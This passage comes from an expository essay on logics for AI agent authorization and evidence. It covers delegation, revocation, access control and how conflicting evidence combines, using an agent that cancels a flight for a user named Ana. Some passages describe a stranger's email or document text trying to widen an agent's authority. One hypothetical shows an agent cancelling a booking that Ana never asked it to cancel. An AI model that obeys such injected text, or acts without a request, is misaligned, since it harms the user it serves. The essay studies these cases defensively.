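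A checker can't fix a bad policy, though. If Ana's delegation is unlimited, the five-line derivation of Ok(H) passes, because the agent's signature is genuine and every step follows. A checker that examined certificates immediately before each action would accept it too.

Policies are also often unfinished, and Gheorghiu's own method proves what a policy guarantees however its pending decisions turn out. In one example, Alice, Bob or Carol will chair a conference, and the organizers want to confirm before the appointment that the chair cannot review a paper they co-authored. Ana's employer could similarly check that she can never approve her own expensive cancellations, even before naming an approver. The method assumes that people may add rules to a policy but never withdraw them.

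### Delegation that someone can withdraw

*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules a data export for an organization, which then revokes a grant it had made to the agent's manager. The export must not go ahead if the agent's permission came only through the manager, but it may if the organization had also granted the agent permission directly. Before the revocation, the agent can do the same things in both cases, so a list of its current permissions can't distinguish them.

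Choi and colleagues call what a system has to remember its *residual authorization state*. Two histories share this state only if every future sequence of grants, revocations and uses is valid after both or after neither. The number of states can be very large. Suppose an owner grants a right to party 1, party 1 grants it to party 2, and so on up to party N. There may also be shortcuts, such as a grant from the owner straight to party 3. While the chain is intact, shortcuts don't change who can reach whom, but once someone breaks the chain, a shortcut can determine who keeps access. Any combination of the N(N − 1)/2 possible shortcuts can be present, so the same pattern of access can correspond to at least 2^(N(N−1)/2) residual states, or about 35 trillion for ten parties.

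A system needs only 45 bits to record which of the 45 shortcuts exist. Choi and colleagues prove that the memory required grows in proportion to N when nobody can revoke anything, and to N² when they can. The system must keep the right facts, and a summary that lists only what each agent may do now omits them.

They also tested language models on pairs of episodes with identical current permissions, the same later revocation and the same question, but opposite correct answers. A pair counted as right only if the model answered correctly for both episodes. Four open-weight models worked from an automatic extract of events, limited to 256 tokens (short pieces of text), and each got 0 to 2 of 16 pairs right. When they also received a trusted Allow or Deny decision for the question, each got 15 or 16 right.

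The high scores are unsurprising, since the models only had to follow someone else's decision. A more worrying result came from another part of the study, where the models updated their own memories as events arrived. Some of these memories did not describe a valid set of grants, and models sometimes answered wrongly even from memories that were valid and sufficient for the test questions. It seems safer to keep the record of grants in ordinary software outside the model. Choi and colleagues also tried a hard gate that compared each proposed action with a trusted record. The gate limited unauthorized effects but didn't improve the agent's proposals.

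### Tying authority to a task

The confused deputy problem arises because Ana's agent holds her hotel password while it works on her flight. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (Gallo, 2026) assigns authority to a step in a particular causal history, and holding a key or password is not enough. The same agent with the same key may be entitled to change a file in one history and not in another.

Each step in Gallo's model carries a set of privileges, each pairing an operation with a resource. A later step is valid only if it continues the one before it and adds no privileges. Suppose Ana's request begins a history with the single privilege (cancel, B1), leaving aside the searches the agent needs. The agent then finds the bookings and reads the stranger's email. It still has the hotel password, but (cancel, hotel) was not in the first set, so it can't appear in any later one. The model also restricts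 which programs may carry on the task, and later steps can only tighten that restriction. If Ana's employer requires them all to run on company machines, no helper agent can drop the requirement.

The proof covers only steps inside the history. An agent might still cancel the hotel in a separate session, prompted by something it read during Ana's task. To exclude this, Gallo needs two more assumptions, that every action passes through the checks and that the system can trace each effect to the request that caused it. The second assumption comes close to the basis condition, that the agent acts *because* Ana asked. Gallo's model relies on this causal information but doesn't show how to obtain it.

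Privileges can also be too crude. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, point out that permission to use a mail tool doesn't specify which mail the agent may send. They propose granting *effects*, such as data disclosed to a named person, a change to a record or money spent. In Ana's case, the grant might let the agent cancel B1 at a cost of up to 200 euros but not change any other booking. Permission to use the cancellation tool would have allowed C, D and H.

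Wei and Xiong prove five results about this model, each under stated assumptions. One is that data cannot widen authority, so a document that contains the words "also copy Bob" adds no recipient to the grant. Another is that checking effects is sound if every tool comes with a true description of what it does. If the airline's cancellation tool also cancels a linked hotel and its description omits this, the guarantee fails. They do not measure how the model performs in a deployed system.

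The stranger's email may still be useful as information. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, separate information that influences a decision from information that grants authority. If the stranger writes that the hotel has closed for repairs, the agent could check this and tell Ana, who could then decide about the room.

### Permission without a request

Abadi and colleagues note that the statement after "says" may or may not be an imperative, and that their formalism does not distinguish the two. This is a serious gap for judging warrant, because Ana's request to cancel and her mere permission to cancel both become "Ana says Ok(C)", though only the request gives the agent a reason to cancel.

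The gap remains under restricted delegation. Suppose Ana has authorized her agent to cancel Lisbon flights and has asked for nothing today. The agent decides by itself to cancel B1 and says Ok(C). The delegation implies that Ana says Ok(C), and because she controls Ok(C), the cancellation is authorized. Ana was planning to fly and would object strongly, but the airline has no reason to object, since it only needs to know that the agent was allowed to cancel.

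An agent that fails in the opposite way, by ignoring Ana's request and canceling nothing, also breaks no access rule. Zhou and Zhang distinguish authority, permissions, grants and approvals, but all four concern what an agent *may* do. Wei and Xiong's central claim is that authorization, not model alignment, is the control plane for AI agents. That is plausible for preventing unauthorized effects, but an authorization system cannot determine whether an agent did what Ana asked.

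Access-control logic is still a good way to represent who said what. It keeps Ana's authority separate from the stranger's, provided the delegation is narrow and the records of who spoke are accurate. The case must include Ana's request a second time, as R, because Reason(C) depends on her having asked, and Ok(C) can be true even if she didn't.

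## Attaching reasons to statements with justification logic

The access-control formulas can show that Ana, and not the stranger, authorized a cancellation, but not why the agent thinks B1 is the flight she meant. To record that reason, we need the notation t:X, where the justification term t names the reason for X.

### From proofs to reasons

The idea comes from mathematics, where Kurt Gödel proposed a logic in 1933 in which □X means "X is provable". *What Are Justification Logics?* (Fitting, 2018) gives his conditions: whatever is provable is true, Y is provable if X and X → Y both are, and proofs can be checked (□X → □□X). Together with a rule that every theorem is provable, these conditions give the standard modal logic S4.

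Gödel saw that □ could not mean provability in an actual formal system of arithmetic. The S4 principle that whatever is provable is true includes □⊥ → ⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction, and this amounts to the claim that the system is consistent. Since S4 counts its own theorems as provable, the system would have to prove its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out for any consistent system with enough arithmetic.

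In a 1938 lecture in Vienna, Kurt Gödel suggested replacing "X is provable" with "t is a proof of X", for a particular t. This is a much safer statement, because anyone can check t line by line. The lecture wasn't published until 1995. By then Sergei Artemov had independently arrived at the same idea and developed it into the Logic of Proofs, the first justification logic. Later systems let t be any kind of reason, such as a booking record or a message from Ana.

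### Combining reasons

The simplest terms are variables, which stand for unspecified reasons, and constants, which stand for reasons that the modeller doesn't analyse further. Four axioms govern them in the Logic of Proofs:

- Application: s:(X → Y) → (t:X → [s·t]:Y). A reason for an implication and a reason for its first half combine into a reason for its second half. This is principle K with the reasons written in.
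- Sum: s:X → [s+t]:X, and t:X → [s+t]:X. Adding more evidence to a reason leaves it a reason.
- Factivity: t:X → X. Whatever has a justification is true.
- Positive introspection: t:X → !t:(t:X). If t justifies X, then !t justifies the claim that it does.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on justification logic compares a sum to two volumes of an encyclopedia. If one volume answers a question, the two together also answer it. The entry's example of !t is a referee's report certifying that a proof is correct. The basic logic, J, has only application and sum, so its reasons can be mistaken.

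In Ana's case, let w be the record of her message and v the search display showing one reservation. Let k be the agent's reason for thinking that if she made the request and only B1 fits, then cancelling B1 is what she asked for.

1. k:(R → (U → G)) (premise)
2. w:R (premise)
3. v:U (premise)
4. [k·w]:(U → G) (from 1 and 2, by application)
5. [(k·w)·v]:G (from 4 and 3, by application)

The earlier derivation of G reached the same conclusion, but this one includes the premises in its last line, so anyone who copies only that line keeps them. The term (k·w)·v is an audit trail, recording that the agent applied its reading of the request to the message and then the result to the search display. If the airline later admits that the display hides reservations, an auditor can find every conclusion whose term contains v. If the agent had opened B2 instead and read a colleague's name there, the modeller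 could call that record n, and the last line would be [(k·w)·n]:G.

The trail stops at G, so a reason to cancel still requires a further premise such as G → Reason(C).

Sum makes the trail less informative. If e is the stranger's email about the hotel, then [v+e]:U follows from v:U, although the email has nothing to do with flights. A term with a plus sign may include evidence that the statement doesn't depend on. Some justification logics leave sum out, which seems better for an audit.

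### A reason for every theorem

The derivation used no laws of logic as premises, but a small change would require one. If the modeller had written the first premise as k:((R ∧ U) → G), the agent would need a reason for R ∧ U. Application alone can't combine w and v into such a reason, so the agent would also need a reason c for the logical law R → (U → (R ∧ U)). The term for G would then be k·((c·w)·v).

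The constant specification is the list of such constants and the axioms they justify. An empty list describes an absolutely sceptical agent, for whom no logical law is justified. Such an agent can still make the five-line derivation above, because the derivation's premises supply every reason it uses. A list is *axiomatically appropriate* if every axiom has a constant, including the axioms that the list itself adds.

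With an axiomatically appropriate list, the logic has a property called internalization: whenever X is a theorem, there is some term t for which t:X is a theorem too. The proof works through the derivation of X one line at a time:

- If a line is an axiom, the list provides a constant for it.
- If a line Y follows from earlier lines Z → Y and Z, those lines already have terms s and t. By application, s·t is a term for Y.

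The last line is X, so X gets a term, and that term reproduces the steps of the proof.

Unlike internalization, which starts from theorems of justification logic, the realization theorem starts from theorems of ordinary modal logic. It is easy to check that replacing every term in a theorem of the Logic of Proofs with a box gives a theorem of S4. Artemov proved the harder converse, that one can replace the boxes in any theorem of S4 with terms and get a theorem of the Logic of Proofs. For example, □(U → G) → (□U → □G) becomes x:(U → G) → (y:U → [x·y]:G). The variables x and y act as inputs, and x·y is the output computed from them. Fitting describes the result as a kind of input and output structure for the theorems of S4.

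This is a strong reason to think that justification logic refines epistemic logic rather than studying something else. But the theorem covers only logical truths. If an agent's log contains just □U, which is not a logical truth, we can't use realization to recover whether the agent opened B2 or asked Ana. Roman Kuznets also proved that realizing all of S4 requires some circular constants, which justify axioms that mention those same constants. The weaker modal logic K, which corresponds to J, can be realized without them.

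Terms also make justification logic hyperintensional, which means it can distinguish logically equivalent statements. Fermat's last theorem and 0 = 0 are both provable, so they are true in the same possible worlds, and the box can't distinguish them. But a proof of 0 = 0 is not a proof of Fermat's last theorem, so for the same t, t:X can be true when X is 0 = 0 and false when X is Fermat's last theorem. Given a proof that the two statements are equivalent, application combines it with the proof of 0 = 0 into a proof of Fermat's last theorem.

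### When t:X is true

The axioms show how reasons combine but not when a formula such as v:U is true. The usual models add one component to possible worlds, an evidence function, which lists the worlds at which a given term is admissible evidence for a given statement. Then t:X is true at a world when two things hold:

1. X is true at every world accessible from it, meaning every world that fits what the agent believes.
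2. t is admissible evidence for X at that world.

Admissible evidence is not conclusive. Fitting compares it to testimony at a jury trial, which a judge may admit as relevant while leaving its truth to the jury. The search display is admissible evidence for U even if Ana has a second Lisbon flight. For v:U to be true, the first clause also requires the agent to believe U. If the agent considers a second match possible, U is false in some world it has not ruled out, so v:U is false even though v remains admissible.

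A different problem arises when the agent believes U for some other reason. Suppose the agent never opened B2 but asked Ana, who said she has only one Lisbon booking. The record inside B2, n, is admissible evidence for U, and the agent believes U, so both clauses hold and n:U is true. In the model, n therefore counts as the agent's reason for believing U, even though the agent has never seen n.

Giordani (2015), in *A new framework for justification logic*, separates two relations that this definition treats as one. [t]X means that t could justify X, whether or not anyone has noticed. E(t, X) means that the agent has admitted t as a reason for X. The agent that only asked Ana satisfies [n]U but not E(n, U). The reverse is also possible, since an agent can admit a bad reason. Someone checking the agent's conduct needs E(t, X), because basis (the condition that the agent acts *because* of the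 request) depends on the reasons the agent used, not on every reason available in the booking system.

Giordani also weakens the axioms for agents that need time to think. Suppose an agent has admitted a reason for X → Y and a reason for X. In his non-ideal system, the agent doesn't automatically admit the combined reason for Y, but it would after some series of inferential steps. This fits the agent that had the fare and the fee but never added them up.

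### The red barn

A well-known puzzle shows how naming the reasons for a belief can help. A driver passes through an area that, unknown to her, is full of papier-mâché barns. She looks at a real barn and believes that it is a barn. Most people think she doesn't know this, since she would have believed the same of a fake. But the barn is red and none of the fakes are, so she does seem to know that it is a *red* barn. She also knows that every red barn is a barn. She therefore appears to know that it is a red barn, and that this implies it is a barn, without knowing that it is a barn.

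If □ means knowledge, this is a counterexample to principle K, also known as closure under implication. Some philosophers have concluded that knowledge isn't closed. In justification logic, the case starts from three reasons:

1. x:Barn (she has a reason to think it is a barn, from its general look)
2. y:(Barn ∧ Red) (she has a reason to think it is a red barn, from the red façade)
3. a:((Barn ∧ Red) → Barn) (a law of logic)
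4. [a·y]:Barn (from 3 and 2, by application)

The derivation gives her knowledge that it is a barn for the reason a·y. Her other reason, x, does not give her this knowledge, and closure does not require it to. The question "Does she know that it is a barn?" is poorly posed because the answer depends on which of her reasons is meant.

I think this dissolves the apparent counterexample rather neatly, but nothing in the four lines marks y as a reason that yields knowledge and x as one that doesn't. The modeller has to add that distinction from the story about the fakes. Similarly, an auditor who sees v:U and n:U in a log can tell from the formulas that these are different reasons for U, but not that reading the name on B2 is the better one.

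### When the evidence conflicts

The search that displayed one reservation also reported two matches. Let z be that count, taken as a reason for ¬U. In this logic ¬U is short for U → ⊥, so application works on it as on any other implication:

1. z:(U → ⊥) (premise)
2. v:U (premise)
3. [z·v]:⊥ (from 1 and 2, by application)

The agent now has a reason for a contradiction. Since a contradiction implies everything, a constant c for the law ⊥ → H gives [c·(z·v)]:H, a reason to believe that the agent cancels the hotel.

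In the basic logic J the damage is limited, because a reason for H doesn't make H true. One model of the premises has a single world from which no world is accessible. Every statement is then trivially true at every accessible world, so any admissible reason counts, including conflicting ones, but H can still be false at that single world. An auditor who finds z·v inside the faulty term can also see which two pieces of evidence clashed. With a box operator instead of a term, the auditor would see only that the agent believes everything.

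But J can't resolve this conflict. The new evidence doesn't remove v:U, so the agent still has [(k·w)·v]:G, its reason for thinking that Ana asked it to cancel B1. Combining the evidence doesn't help either. By the sum axioms, v+z justifies U because v does, and it justifies ¬U because z does. A sensible person who looked at the display and the count together would stop believing U, but further evidence can't have that effect in J because sum never removes a reason. Removing one requires an addition to the logic, such as the evidence elimination in a 2012 paper by Bryan Renne, cited in *Temporal Justification Logic* (2017).

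A better analysis is that v supports U only indirectly. The display establishes only S, that the search displays one reservation, and the agent gets from S to U with a further reason d for S → U. This locates the error in d, the assumption that the search displays everything it finds. But d:(S → U) remains a premise, and application keeps using it. The agent actually assumed that *normally*, if the search displays one reservation, only one fits, and → cannot express "normally". Default justification logic, discussed later, adds rules that can express it.

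### What factivity changes

With factivity, v:U implies U and z:¬U implies ¬U. The premises then contradict each other, and H follows from them, not just a reason for H. Fitting notes that ¬(t:X ∧ u:¬X) is a theorem of the Logic of Proofs, so contradictory justifications cannot exist there. The weaker consistency axiom (t:⊥ → ⊥) also rules them out, but it allows a reason to support something false.

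| Axiom added to J | Can v justify U when U is false? | Can v:U and z:¬U both hold? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes, and [z·v]:⊥ follows |
| Consistency | Yes | No |
| Factivity | No | No |

Under factivity, the modeller has to withdraw a premise, and which one depends on whose seat B2 is. If it belongs to Ana's colleague, U is true and the count never justified ¬U. If it is Ana's own, the display never justified U. The agent sees the same screen in both cases, so it can't tell from its evidence whether v:U holds. This makes factive justification a poor guide for an agent that hasn't yet opened B2.

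Factivity can also make a bad reason look good. Bertrand Russell described a man who believes that the late Prime Minister's last name began with B because he thinks the Prime Minister was Mr. Balfour. The belief is true, but because the Prime Minister was Sir Henry Campbell Bannerman. Similarly, suppose that B2 is the colleague's seat, and that the agent has both the display, v, and the name it read on B2, n. From n:U and n:U → U it follows that U is true. An implication is true whenever its second half is true, so v:U → U also holds, which makes the display seem as reliable as the name.

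The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry calls this induced factivity and tests for it by deleting the premise n:U, keeping n:U → U, and checking whether v:U → U still follows. It doesn't, because in a model with one world, no accessible worlds and U false, v:U can be true while n is not admissible evidence for U. An auditor could use the same method to check whether a case for G depends on a particular record.

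In *Epistemic Modeling with Justifications*, Artemov (2017) goes further and argues that existing models don't fairly represent situations like Russell's, in which justifications are fallible. His own models take justifications as the basic objects and define belief and knowledge in terms of them. They separate the justifications an agent accepts from those that produce knowledge. In Ana's case, the agent could accept both v and n while only n produced knowledge. The modeller still has to decide which justifications produce knowledge and which are merely accepted.

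An agent that hasn't opened B2 might do better to record possibilities. Marin, Padhiar and Shillito (2026), in *Intuitionistic Justification Logic, Semantically*, study a logic with a second kind of term, called a satisfier. The formula ⟨m⟩X means roughly that m is a situation in which X holds, so X is at least consistent. Let m be the situation in which B2 is the colleague's seat, and m′ the one in which it is Ana's. The agent can accept both ⟨m⟩U and ⟨m′⟩¬U without contradiction. The axioms also let it combine a reason for U → G with ⟨m⟩U to get ⟨(k·w)⋆m⟩G, which means that, for all the agent can tell, cancelling B1 *may* be what Ana asked for. That is about as much as the agent can conclude from the screen, and it gives the agent grounds to look further but not to cancel.

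This works only if the agent stops treating the count as a full reason for ¬U. The same axioms yield a satisfier for ⊥ from z:¬U and ⟨m⟩U, and another axiom rules out such a satisfier. Someone must therefore decide to downgrade the evidence before the logic can represent the doubt.

### Reasons without weights or credentials

J gives every reason the same weight. A glance at a search page and a signed confirmation from Ana are both written as a term, a colon and a statement, and nothing marks the confirmation as stronger. Graded versions include Milnikel's logic of uncertain justifications, Ghari's fuzzy justification logics and a family of probabilistic ones. *The Complexity of Non-Iterated Probabilistic Justification Logic* (2015) examines the computational complexity of the probabilistic family. These logics let a modeller record how good the search page is as evidence, but the modeller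 still has to find that out by other means.

The logic also doesn't examine where its basic reasons come from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, it doesn't analyse what it means for t to justify X, much as ordinary logic doesn't analyse what makes p ∨ q true beyond its truth table. A careless modeller could write e:R, using the stranger's email as the reason to believe that Ana made the request, and the derivation of G would still work with e in place of w. Someone who knew what e was could spot the mistake in the audit trail, but checking the source requires the access-control formulas and the records behind them.

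Constant specifications have the same weakness on the logical side. Marin and colleagues still leave them for the modeller to choose, and each choice gives a different logic. *Justification Logic of the Lambda Calculus* (Ghilezan and Padhiar, 2026) does without them. Its terms are programs in the lambda calculus, a simple model of computation in which a program of the right type is also a proof. These programs can represent the logical laws directly, so internalization holds without a list of constants.

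Ghilezan and Padhiar prove that X → x:X holds in their logic for every variable x, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants an audit trail. If Ana made the request, then w:R is true, but so are e:R and the same formula with any other variable. Since the logic is also factive, x:X is equivalent to X, and a variable no longer singles out a reason. The logic also has no ⊥ and no negation, so the agent couldn't write down that the count is a reason for ¬U. These aren't defects in a logic of programs, where a variable is a placeholder for any proof, but they show that putting terms into formulas isn't enough to track evidence.

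### The cost of an explicit reason

In epistemic logic, the agent counted as knowing that the cancellation costs over 200 euros (F) because it knew the fare and the fee. In justification logic, F also needs a term that represents the reason for it. If x is the reason for the two figures and s is the reason why they imply F, then s·x is a reason for F, written [s·x]:F. The agent's knowledge of F now depends on the arithmetic, which s has to contain.

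Justification logic doesn't entirely remove logical omniscience, however. If arithmetic counts as part of the logic, internalization guarantees that a suitable s exists, and application then makes [s·x]:F true whether or not the agent has done any addition. The agent still has some reason for every consequence of what it knows, so any useful improvement must come from considering the size of that reason.

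In *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem*, Artemov and Kuznets (2009) ask how much work it takes to get from the claim "X is known" to a proof of X. A rational agent should be able to take a simple logical step, and even the longest proof consists of simple steps, so no particular step marks the point where ordinary competence becomes omniscience. A system passes their strong test if some algorithm can turn every valid claim of this form into a proof of X in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the claim's length.

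Standard epistemic logics fail this test unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. The formula □X is only one symbol longer than X and contains no hint of how to prove it. *Logical omniscience as infeasibility* (Artemov and Kuznets, 2014) uses two famous theorems as examples. Stating Fermat's last theorem did not help anyone know that it was true, but the term that the proof assistant Coq produced for the four colour theorem contains enough information for a computer to reconstruct and check the proof. A justification term plays the same role as the Coq term, and justification logics pass the strong test under suitable conditions on their constants.

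Those conditions matter to anyone who wants to check a term by machine:

- If the constant specification is finite, checking whether t:X is a theorem takes polynomial time.
- If each constant may cover several general forms of axiom, the problem is in NP: a correct answer of "yes" has a short certificate, but finding it may be slow.
- For some constant specifications, no algorithm can do it at all.

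These results concern checking a term that someone has already supplied. Artemov and Kuznets point out that finding a term for a given X may be infeasible. The test also measures effort against the length of the whole claim, so even an absurdly long term passes. Neither point matters for Ana's agent, whose term for G has three parts, but both would matter for a case that drew on thousands of records.

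A modeller may also want to know whether premises such as v:U and z:¬U can all be true together. *Justification logic enjoys the strong finite model property* (2015) shows that, for a range of justification logics, searching models of limited size is enough to find out. The search is probably easier than in the corresponding modal logics. *NEXP-completeness and Universal Hardness Results for Justification Logic* (Achilleos, 2015) reports that the problem is PSPACE-complete for the modal logics K, T and S4, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. For J, its factive version and the Logic of Proofs, the problem is in a class only one level above NP.

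That advantage can disappear when several agents exchange reasons. In the systems that Achilleos studies, one agent may accept another's justifications as its own, or verify them. With suitable links between agents, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete with two agents and complete for exponential time with three. Achilleos also constructs a logic of this kind that is harder still, and probably harder than its modal counterpart. Ana's example would involve three agents if we count her own agent, her employer's approval system and the airline.

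## Combining incomplete and conflicting evidence

In justification logic, an agent with one reason for U and another for ¬U ends up with a reason for a contradiction, and further evidence can't remove it. Van Benthem and Pacuit (2011), in *Dynamic Logics of Evidence-Based Belief*, start from the assumption that sources may be wrong and may disagree. Their evidence models have three parts:

- a set of possible worlds
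- a family of evidence sets, each containing the worlds that one piece of evidence leaves open
- a list of which propositions are true at each world

The two constraints are that no evidence set is empty, so no single piece of evidence contradicts itself, and that the set of all worlds always counts as evidence. An evidence set can still leave out the actual world, which makes that evidence false, and two sets can have no world in common, which puts them in conflict. In the simplest models, the only ones needed here, the agent has the same evidence at every world. This amounts to assuming that the agent knows what evidence it has.

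### Four worlds and three pieces of evidence

Suppose the agent asks Ana about the second match, and she replies, "I have only one." It has also read the fare page, which gives the fare and the fee. With U and F in play there are four worlds:

| World | U | F | Count of two matches | Ana's remark | Fare page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | true | true | rules out | leaves open | leaves open |
| x2 | true | false | rules out | leaves open | rules out |
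| x3 | false | true | leaves open | rules out | leaves open |
| x4 | false | false | leaves open | rules out | rules out |

An agent has evidence for a statement if the statement is true throughout some evidence set. This agent therefore has evidence for U from the remark and evidence for ¬U from the count, but none for U ∧ ¬U. It also has no single piece of evidence for U ∧ F, so it must combine the remark with the fare page to support U ∧ F.

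Belief takes more than evidence. The agent puts together as many pieces as it can without contradiction, in every way it can, and believes whatever is true in all of these maximal combinations. There are two here:

1. The remark and the fare page together leave only x1.
2. The count and the fare page together leave only x3.

F is true in both, so the agent believes that cancelling B1 costs over 200 euros. U is true in x1 and false in x3, so the agent believes neither U nor ¬U. This seems like the right response to the screen, because the conflict over U doesn't affect other questions, and the agent can ask the employer for approval while it is still finding out which flight Ana means.

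### When there is too much evidence

Van Benthem and Pacuit considered only finite models. *Justified belief, knowledge, and the topology of evidence* (Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues, 2022) gives an infinite model in which the definition fails. In terms of fees, the worlds are the possible fees of 0, 1, 2, 3 euros and so on, and for every number n the agent has a message that the fee is at least n.

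A combination counts as consistent if every finite part of it is. Any finite set of these messages is consistent, because a large enough fee satisfies them all. The only maximal combination therefore contains every message. But no fee satisfies every message, so this combination leaves no worlds open. Every statement is then trivially true in all the worlds left open, and the agent believes everything, including contradictions.

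Baltag and colleagues repair the definition in three steps:

1. Combined evidence is any non-empty overlap of finitely many pieces.
2. An argument for X consists of one or more pieces of combined evidence, each of which supports X. It leaves open every world that at least one of them leaves open.
3. A justification for X is an argument for X that overlaps with every piece of combined evidence the agent has.

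The agent believes X if and only if it has a justification for X. These definitions come from topology, which studies families of sets closed under finite intersections and arbitrary unions. The sets in such a family are called open, and a set is dense if it overlaps every non-empty open set. The arguments are the non-empty open sets that the evidence generates, so a justification is a dense open set.

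Every argument leaves some world open, so no argument supports a contradiction, and the agent with infinitely many messages no longer believes a contradiction. But it still believes, for each n, that the fee is at least n, and no fee fits all of those beliefs. The repair guarantees only that any finite set of an agent's beliefs is consistent.

When the agent has finitely many pieces of evidence, the old and new definitions agree, but in infinite models each can yield beliefs that the other doesn't. Suppose we add a world in which the airline refuses to cancel at any price, and no message rules out that world. The agent then concludes under the old definition that the airline will refuse, but not under the new one, because no finite number of messages rules out every price. The new definition's result suits an agent that can only combine finitely many messages.

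Ana's case is finite, so the new test should give the same answers as before. The natural candidate to justify F is the fare page (x1 and x3), and the natural candidate for U is Ana's remark (x1 and x2):

| Combined evidence | Worlds left open | Overlaps with the fare page? | Overlaps with the remark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | x3, x4 | yes | no |
| Remark | x1, x2 | yes | yes |
| Fare page | x1, x3 | yes | yes |
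| Remark and fare page | x1 | yes | yes |
| Count and fare page | x3 | yes | no |

F passes. U fails, and no other argument could change that, because the remark already leaves open every world where U is true. The count fails as a justification for ¬U in the same way.

Baltag and colleagues call their view of justification essentially coherentist. On this view, a belief is justified when its support fits with the rest of the agent's evidence. Every piece of evidence, including direct observation, must meet this requirement.

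### Adding and removing evidence

Suppose the agent now opens B2 and reads a colleague's name. If it only adds this to its evidence, it still doesn't believe U. The name supports U, as Ana's remark did, but the count still conflicts with both. As long as the count stays in the family, some maximal combination contains it, so adding more evidence will never make the agent believe U.

This is less absurd than it sounds, because van Benthem and Pacuit define operations for removing evidence as well as adding it. If the agent removes its evidence for ¬U, it deletes every set that supports ¬U, which here means the count. The remark and the fare page remain and agree on x1, so the agent believes both U and F.

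The strongest operation is a public announcement, which treats the new information as infallible. Announcing U deletes x3 and x4 from the model. This leaves the count with no worlds, so it is removed from the evidence, and leaves the fare page with only x1. Van Benthem and Pacuit break an announcement down into adding U as evidence, removing the evidence against it, and building U into every other piece of evidence.

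So somebody has to decide whether the name on B2 is certain or whether the count is worthless. The logic gives the consequences of that decision but no basis for making it.

Removing the evidence for a belief can also leave the belief in place. Suppose the agent that has dropped the count and believes U ∧ F removes its evidence for U ∧ F. No single piece of evidence supports that conjunction, so the operation deletes nothing and the agent still believes it. To give up the belief, the agent must remove the remark or the fare page.

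A stranger result concerns beliefs that rest on incompatible stories. Van Benthem and Pacuit show that an agent can believe a statement and yet give it up whichever way some other question turns out. To see how, replace Ana's evidence with two new sources that disagree about when B1 departs. Every report on the airline's website implies that it is a morning flight, and every report from the phone line implies that it is an evening flight, so the agent can't combine a report from one with a report from the other. On the point at issue they report:

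- Website: U is true, and F is true exactly when U is.
- Phone line: U is false, and F is true exactly when U is false.

Each source leads to F by a different route, so the agent believes F. Suppose it then learns for certain that U is true. This rules out the phone line's first report but not its second, which now implies ¬F. The website still implies F, so the agent is undecided. Learning ¬U would also leave it undecided, with the roles of the sources swapped. The agent therefore believes that it needs the employer's approval, but would stop believing this as soon as it learned which flight Ana meant.

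### Knowledge and misleading evidence

Baltag and colleagues define knowledge as *correctly* justified belief. The agent knows X if it has a justification for X that is itself true, meaning that the justification includes the actual world. This is stricter than requiring a true belief with some justification, whether or not that justification is true. Suppose the agent's only evidence is an old summary page, which lists one Lisbon flight with a cancellation cost of 215 euros. Ana actually has two Lisbon flights, and cancelling B1 does cost over 200 euros, so the actual world is x3. The agent believes F, F is true, and the page justifies it. But the page leaves open only x1, so the justification is false and the agent doesn't know F.

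Knowledge of this kind is fallible, and the agent can lose it. Let the actual world be x1, where B2 is the colleague's seat. With only the remark and the fare page as evidence, the agent knows U. Once it also takes the count as evidence for ¬U, it no longer even believes U, although U is still true and Ana's remark was correct.

True evidence can also make an agent lose knowledge. Suppose the agent has Ana's remark and a help page, which wrongly states that cancelling costs over 200 euros if and only if the traveller has a second matching booking. The help page leaves open x2 and x3. The remark overlaps with it at x2, so the agent still has a true justification for U and knows U. The agent then reads the accurate fare page. Together, the two pages leave open only x3, where U is false. The remark doesn't overlap with that combination, so the agent no longer knows U.

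Baltag and colleagues allow for this, because they require knowledge to withstand new evidence only if that evidence isn't misleading, and true evidence can mislead. The older defeasibility theories of knowledge, which Keith Lehrer and Peter Klein defended, are more demanding. By the weaker standard, an agent that loses U in this way did know it at the start. Someone deciding whether to cancel a flight therefore has reason not to treat the fact that the agent knew U this morning as decisive.

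### Pooling evidence

In Ana's case, the employer's approval system may have its own evidence about what B1 costs. We can extend the definitions to a group by pooling everyone's evidence and running the same test. Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes (2025) show in *Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models (Extended Version)* that, under this approach, a group can fail to believe something that every member knows.

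One example is a murder trial. Charles is guilty if he was caught in the act or if he intended to kill, and both are true. Alice, who leads the jury, has accurate testimony about his intent and a false alibi from a friend. Detective Bob has an accurate eyewitness report and fabricated love letters that suggest no intent.

| | True evidence | False evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | He intended to kill | He was not caught in the act |
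| Bob | He was caught in the act | He did not intend to kill |

Alice's evidence of an alibi for Charles is compatible with intent, so she has a true justification for his guilt. Bob's letters are compatible with Charles having been caught in the act, so Bob also has a true justification for Charles's guilt. But when they pool their evidence, the alibi and the letters form a consistent case for innocence. Nothing that supports guilt is consistent with that case, so the group doesn't believe that Charles is guilty.

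Earlier critics took such results as an objection to the definition and proposed alternatives under which a group always knows what its members know. Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes reply that members can't share just their knowledge, because they can't tell it apart from their other beliefs. They can at most share all their evidence, and the three prove that what each member then believes and knows is exactly what the definition attributed to the group beforehand. A weaker principle still holds: if one member knows X and the group believes X, the group knows X. The logic of individuals and the whole group has a complete set of axioms, and an algorithm can decide which formulas are valid. Finding a complete set of axioms for arbitrary subgroups is still an open problem.

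This is a good reason for AI agents to exchange evidence and not just conclusions. If Ana's agent and the approval system each reported only "F", both reports would look well supported, and neither system would discover that their false evidence combined into a case against F.

### Other logics underneath

The models so far rely on classical logic. Sedlár (2026), in *Non-classical Topological Evidence Logic*, asks whether dense support depends on it. Dense support carries over easily to intuitionistic logic, the constructive logic that Garg and Pfenning use for access control, so one could in principle reason in the same style about who said what and what the evidence supports.

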